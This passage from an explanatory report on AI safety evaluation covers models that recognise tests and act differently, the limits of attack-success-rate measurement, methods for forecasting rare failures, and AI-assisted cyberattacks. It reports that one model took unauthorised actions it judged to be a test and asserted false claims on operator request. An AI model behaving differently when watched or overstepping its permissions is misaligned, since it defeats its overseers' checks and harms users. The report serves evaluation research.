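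Comparing real use before and after the training would avoid the problem. OpenAI's experience with its long-running agent suggests that at least some of the benefit can carry over to real use, but doesn't show how much. An improvement measured only in tests may be an overestimate, especially if the model has also become better at recognising tests.

### When a contrived scenario makes a model behave worse

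A model that notices it is being tested may try to look good, which is the usual worry, or it may decide that nothing in the scenario is real. It may then treat a locked file as part of a puzzle, or a request to deceive someone as an invitation to write fiction. As a result, it may do things it would not do if a real person's files or trust were at stake.

Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied made the right decision less often in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated an incorrect purpose for the evaluation. On its own, this result could mean that the evaluations were harder than the real situations, since the two are difficult to match exactly. But the experiment in which the stated purpose changed the success rate makes misunderstanding a more convincing explanation for at least part of the gap.

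Honesty tests have a similar weakness. MASK is a benchmark that checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, often by giving it a role to play. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) asked models how plausible these roles were, and larger, newer models generally rated most of them implausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to treat one scenario as a fiction-writing exercise. Asking about plausibility can raise suspicion, so the models may have been less sceptical during the test. Even so, a model that says false things only to play a role isn't lying, so a low score on such a test is weak evidence that it would lie to a user.

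Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how hard it can be to draw that line. It scored lower on MASK than other recent Claude models, partly because it was more likely to assert conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, when the operator's instructions asked for them. According to Anthropic, the model's reasoning identified the claims as false but classed the request as low-harm. The answer could be harmless role-play in a test, but it would misinform a real user who did not know about the instructions.

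Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with a tool that translates it into text, mostly in transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning in an early version. In some, the model treated the situation as a test without mentioning it, and behaved well. In others, it treated the environment as fake and the opportunity for an unauthorised action as a test, but took the action anyway. Because both patterns occurred in the same model, no fixed correction to its test results can predict its behaviour in deployment. The transcripts were not a random sample, so they do not show which pattern is more common.

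Harmful actions are still a concern when a model believes its scenario is unreal, because the model can be wrong. An agent at work could mistake an odd but genuine situation for a test and cause real harm. Anthropic now measures how often a model takes seriously harmful actions after concluding that its setting is not real. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were significantly less likely to take such actions than Mythos 5.

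### Making tests harder to recognise

If testers can't predict how awareness of being tested will change a model's behavior, they can try to prevent that awareness. Adding a reassuring sentence to the prompt is an unreliable way to do this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a special marker whenever it took a prompt for a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can also test a model that is already in use. The more effective statement is false when used in a test, and a model that learns to distrust such statements could treat them as another sign of a test.

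Anthropic has taken a different approach with its Petri tool, revising scenarios until models less often say that they are in a test. This makes the scenarios more realistic in the ways that models mention. But models may still often recognize a test without saying so, since stated and internal awareness were only weakly related in the models that Heidari and colleagues studied.

Testing a model on prompts from real conversations removes most of the clues that it is being tested, because people wrote the prompts for their own purposes. In Williams and colleagues' deployment simulation, all three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in actual use. But prompts written for those purposes rarely give a model a serious opportunity to deceive its overseers or sabotage a task. Testers who want to study such behaviour usually have to construct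 the opportunity themselves, and the more tempting they make it, the more it may look like a test.

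## Why can a low failure rate in tests still mean serious failures after release?

A safety test may contain a few hundred or a few thousand requests, while people send billions to popular models. A failure too rare to appear in the test can therefore happen every day after release, and attackers can make it more likely by trying repeatedly. The low rate may also depend on how the testers counted failures.

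A company choosing a coding assistant can mostly ignore rare failures because it cares about the average gain across its staff, which one wasted afternoon hardly changes. But a decision about safety may depend on the worst response a model gives in a year, and an average is of very little use for estimating how bad that response will be.

### What an attack success rate counts

Red-teamers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader judges to have produced harmful output. However, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that many studies instead report the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded, and that the number of tries per request varies widely between studies. In one study they examine, an older method scored 31% with one response per request, while a new method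 scored 89% with 392 responses per request, only one of which had to be harmful. If a request works 1% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The two scores therefore do not show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 harmful requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, without using any attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses counted as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attacks scored 88% on the same model, although with a different grader.

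*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite rule, counting a request as successful only if every attempt works, because it studies how reliable an attack is. If each attempt has a 50% chance of working, five attempts give a success rate of 97% under the "at least one" rule and 3% under the "every one" rule.

The attack success rate also depends on which requests are tested. One of the supposedly harmful requests in the earlier study asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked that study's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They found that answering would clearly break the policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers such requests gets a high attack success rate without doing anything dangerous.

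### How the grader changes the result

In tests of attacks, as in tests of ordinary misbehaviour, a grader's mistakes can make equally safe models look different, even if it is equally accurate about both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each produce harmful output in half of all attacks, and a grader that is right 80% of the time about each. If the grader catches 90% of the first model's harmful outputs but flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful output is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's harmful outputs and flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%.

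*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders with human judgement on 6,642 outputs from attacks on four models. One grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged all of the outputs as harmful. By the study's counts, people judged 5,205 of them, or 78%, to be harmless. (The text gives 78% as the harmful share, but it also says that the lowest harm scores were the most common.) Four other graders did only slightly better on average than a coin flip.

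This sample was unusually hard because it left out the many plain refusals that any grader would recognise. Accuracy across all outputs would be much higher. But an attack success rate counts flagged outputs as successes, so false alarms inflate it.

False alarms also accumulate when testers make many attempts. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, independently each time. After 100 attempts per request, it would count 63% of requests as having produced harmful output, even if none had.

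Graders disagree partly because they define harm differently. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. It then applied eight graders to the same 1,040 outputs from two older Llama models. The table shows the attack success rates according to a human annotator and the two graders that disagreed most about which model was safer.

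| Judged by | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama-3's fake news stories and reviews, while OpenAI's tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The rate also depended on the cutoff. When one grader rated harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% counting scores of 3 or more and 1.3% counting only 5s. The human labels came from one person, so they can't be treated as ground truth. Still, the comparison shows that a gap of a few percentage points between two studies may come entirely from their graders.

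### What happens when an attacker tries again

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt to cause a failure has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A tester who made ten attempts would have a 99% chance of seeing no successes.

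In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent 313 harmful requests, without any attack, to several small open models. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one response graded as harmful.

| Model | One response per request | 10,000 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
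| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may be false alarms, because the grader was StrongREJECT again. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses, 63% of requests would end up in the last column even if every response was harmless. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the grader wrongly flags responses less often than that, at least for Olmo. The models that looked equally safe after one response also differed by ten percentage points after 10,000.

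The formula for independent attempts can be badly wrong when requests differ from one another. Suppose attempts succeed 0.1% of the time on average. If every request has the same 0.1% chance, 1,000 attempts on each will succeed at least once for 63% of requests. But if 1% of requests succeed 10% of the time and the rest never do, the average is still 0.1%, and 1,000 attempts on each will succeed for only 1% of requests. Attempts on the same request are then not independent for a tester who doesn't know which requests can succeed, because each failure makes it more likely that the request never will.

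Testers can estimate how much the requests differ by making a moderate number of attempts on each. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers assumed that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If S(n) is the share of requests that have succeeded within n attempts, the share after a larger number N is approximately:

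S(N) = 1 − [1 − S(n)] × (n / N)^α

Feng and colleagues use the pattern of successes and failures to estimate α, which describes how the success probabilities are spread near zero. When α is small, many requests almost never work, so further attempts add little. If 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts, about 76% will succeed within 1,000 when α is 0.4, but only about 52% will when α is 0.1.

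This method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini reversed within 15 attempts. But the estimate of α applies only to one combination of attack, model, grader and set of requests, so it gives little information about an attacker who makes different requests.

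### Attackers who learn from failure

A fixed test uses requests written in advance, so a failed attempt does not improve the next one. Real attackers can study a refusal and change their approach. Suppose an attacker's chance of success starts at 0.1%, the rate a fixed test would measure, and rises by 0.1 percentage points after every 100 failures, reaching 1% in the last 100 of 1,000 attempts. The probability of at least one success is then 99.6%, compared with 63% if the chance had stayed at 0.1%.

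Providers can also respond to repeated attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided commercial models partly because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended. If a provider suspends an attacker after 20 attempts, a calculation based on 1,000 greatly overstates the risk, unless the attacker can open new accounts. Providers can't suspend someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

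The number of attempts also matters when red-teamers find nothing. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. How much we learn from a failed campaign depends on how often the same campaign would succeed against a safe model and against an unsafe one.

In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1), or about a ninth. A fixed test would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that a model fails 0.05% of the time rather than 0.1%. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. To estimate these success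 rates, testers would have to try the campaign on a model they already know to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no developer reports doing so.

### What a test without failures rules out

When a test finds no failures, the true failure rate could be zero or merely too low for the test to detect. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

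(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If testers check one million randomly chosen conversations and find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about three per million. At an illustrative 100 million conversations a day, that bound corresponds to 300 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, but the test cannot show that. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 600 a day.

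Most published tests are much smaller than a million conversations. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and the widely used AdvBench has 520. The table uses Kaur's figures for the chance that a model will pass a test without any failures.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
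| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Finding no failures on AdvBench is therefore good evidence that a model fails on fewer than 1% of such prompts. It is almost no evidence against a failure rate of one in 10,000, because nearly every model with that rate would also pass. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are useful for common harms, but that developers should look for other kinds of evidence about the rarest ones instead of writing more prompts.

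These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but benchmarks often contain many variations on a few templates. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 0.57% to very roughly 2%.

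A test that finds no failures also applies only to the kind of prompt it used. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave a small Llama model 75 harmful requests in English and found no unsafe responses, which puts the upper bound on the rate of unsafe responses to such requests at about 4%. The same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog produced 35 unsafe responses out of 375, or 9.3%.

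The difference is statistically significant, but the reported p-value of 0.0013 assumes that the 375 translated requests are independent, when they are versions of the same 75. Machine translation and an unchecked automated grader add more uncertainty. Gaikwad's broader argument, that attackers can look for harms that are not on the fixed list defenders test, does not depend on the exact figure.

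### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Developers can learn more from a test without failures if they estimate the probability that each request would produce one. A single response shows only whether the model failed that time. Knowing that a request would produce a harmful response once in 10,000 times is useful even if nobody has seen that response.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict the worst request in a much larger set. They estimate the failure probability for each request in the test, take the ten highest and fit a curve to show how the highest probability grows with the number of requests. If n is the number of requests and p is the failure probability of the worst one, the curve has the form:

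−log₁₀(p) = C × n^(−k)

C and k are constants estimated from the test. In the invented example below, the left side of the equation falls by a third each time the number of requests rises tenfold.

| Number of requests | −log₁₀(p) | Failure probability of the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
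| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested 1,000 of these requests once each would probably see no failures. According to the forecast, the worst of 100,000 requests would fail often enough for an attacker to get a harmful response after a few dozen tries. Jones and colleagues also add up the risk across all requests, because at least one failure can be likely even if each request is unlikely to fail.

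The researchers tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of more than 3,000. Most forecasts were useful, but a developer could not have known in advance which ones would be badly wrong.

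*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimating the probability of a failure can mean missing a real one, while overestimating it causes false alarms or sends testers to the wrong place. The paper proposes a way to score forecasts that accounts for the different consequences of these errors, for probabilities as low as one in a billion.

The method also assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test and that attackers do not adapt. Jones and colleagues did not test it on traffic from a real product, because checking millions or billions of requests would have cost too much. In most of their experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes little computation but ignores other answers that would be equally harmful.

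Angell and colleagues reduce the need for that shortcut. They make a version of the model that is more likely to give harmful answers, collect answers from it and then correct for the change. This technique is called importance sampling:

estimated failure probability = (1 / k) × sum of [P(x) / Q(x)] over the harmful answers

Here k is the total number of answers collected, P(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and Q(x) is the probability that the altered model gives it. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 answers, and the altered model gives the same kinds of harmful answer once in ten. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful, and each is weighted by P(x)/Q(x), or about 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. If the 500 answers came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance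 that none were harmful.

In their experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to give similar results. They also used it to compare 25 harmless rewordings of each request and found that rewording could change the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. In an extreme case, the estimate for one model rose from about one in a million to 19%. A test that uses a single wording can therefore miss a failure that ordinary users would soon find by accident.

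Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest failure probability among the other 70%, with good results. This was easier than predicting failures after release, because the random split put different wordings of the same request in both groups. The method also depends on an automated grader and needs access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders do not have for most leading models. It was tested only on small models giving single answers without extended reasoning, whereas an agent that works for hours has many more ways to fail.

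### AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2026

In cyberattacks, repetition and scale seem to have mattered more than new abilities. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises the agency's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Attackers had combined automated hacking tools, originally built for red-teaming, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

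The NCSC said that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave attackers only what a typical attacker could already obtain. The change was in speed, cost and persistence. The tools searched exhaustively and learned immediately from their failures, so within minutes they could find a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. This fits the NCSC's broader assessment in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will probably not change attackers' goals but is highly likely to increase the speed and scale of their work.

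More attacks do not necessarily mean that models have become better at attacking:

reported incidents = attackers × targets per attacker × success rate per target × share reported

If automation lets each attacker try ten times as many targets, incidents can rise tenfold while the success rate stays the same. Incidents can also rise because more people start using the tools or because victims and investigators get better at recognising incidents. Any of these changes could produce the NCSC's "marked rise", however accurate a model's score on a hacking test was.

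Researchers would need to know which models attackers used and how often the attacks failed to check a test against attacks in the field. They could then see whether models with higher test scores succeeded more often against similar targets, ideally after recording a prediction. Incident reports rarely include failed attempts, so they provide little evidence for this comparison. They provide even less evidence about scores for the most advanced commercial models, because many of these attackers used open models.

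Reports can also lag behind events. Martin's earlier article, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), says that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of newly discovered weaknesses. It appeared on 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC described a rise that had begun in September. A developer who took the lack of reported attacks in October as proof that a worrying test result was exaggerated would have been too hasty.

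On 1 December the NCSC published its next warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which was based on a test. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the warning followed the news that two models had solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built for hacking tests. This result is evidence of greater capability, but the attacks reported in November do not confirm it, because they exploited familiar weaknesses with tools that were already available.

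### Why harmful output is not the same as harm

Most harmful outputs probably never hurt anyone. The person who asked may be curious or testing the model, may lack the skill to use the answer, or may run into other defences. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier research that found many supposedly successful attacks produced invented or useless instructions. Wan and colleagues distinguish between whether a model did what it was asked and whether its output could plausibly cause harm, and found that graders weigh the two differently.

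The difference can be large. Suppose a model produces 300 harmful outputs a day, the upper bound in the earlier example. If 1% go to people who intend to cause harm, 5% of those people can use the output, and defences fail against 10% of them, the expected number of harmful incidents is:

300 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.015 a day

That is between five and six incidents a year instead of about 110,000. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the incidents are, since five attacks on hospitals would matter far more than five convincing fake reviews.

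Multiplying averages in this way can also understate the risk. People who repeat a dangerous request hundreds of times are more likely than other users to intend harm, and they may be more skilled. If half of the 300 outputs went to people with harmful intentions, the same calculation would give about 270 incidents a year. Testers rarely know who receives a model's rare failures, so they cannot assume that the 1% figure for all users applies to those people.

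Other defences stop many attacks. The NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and current tools are so noisy that they are easy to detect. But many organisations don't follow good practice, and the agency warned that future tools may be quieter. Skill is a less reliable barrier in hacking than in the physical biology trial, because a hacking agent can carry out many of the steps for its user, while the novices in the trial had to do the laboratory work themselves.

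Some failures cause harm directly. A model that encourages a vulnerable person to hurt themselves can do damage as soon as that person reads the answer, and an agent that deletes a company's files has already caused the loss. Neither failure requires a user with bad intentions or special skill.
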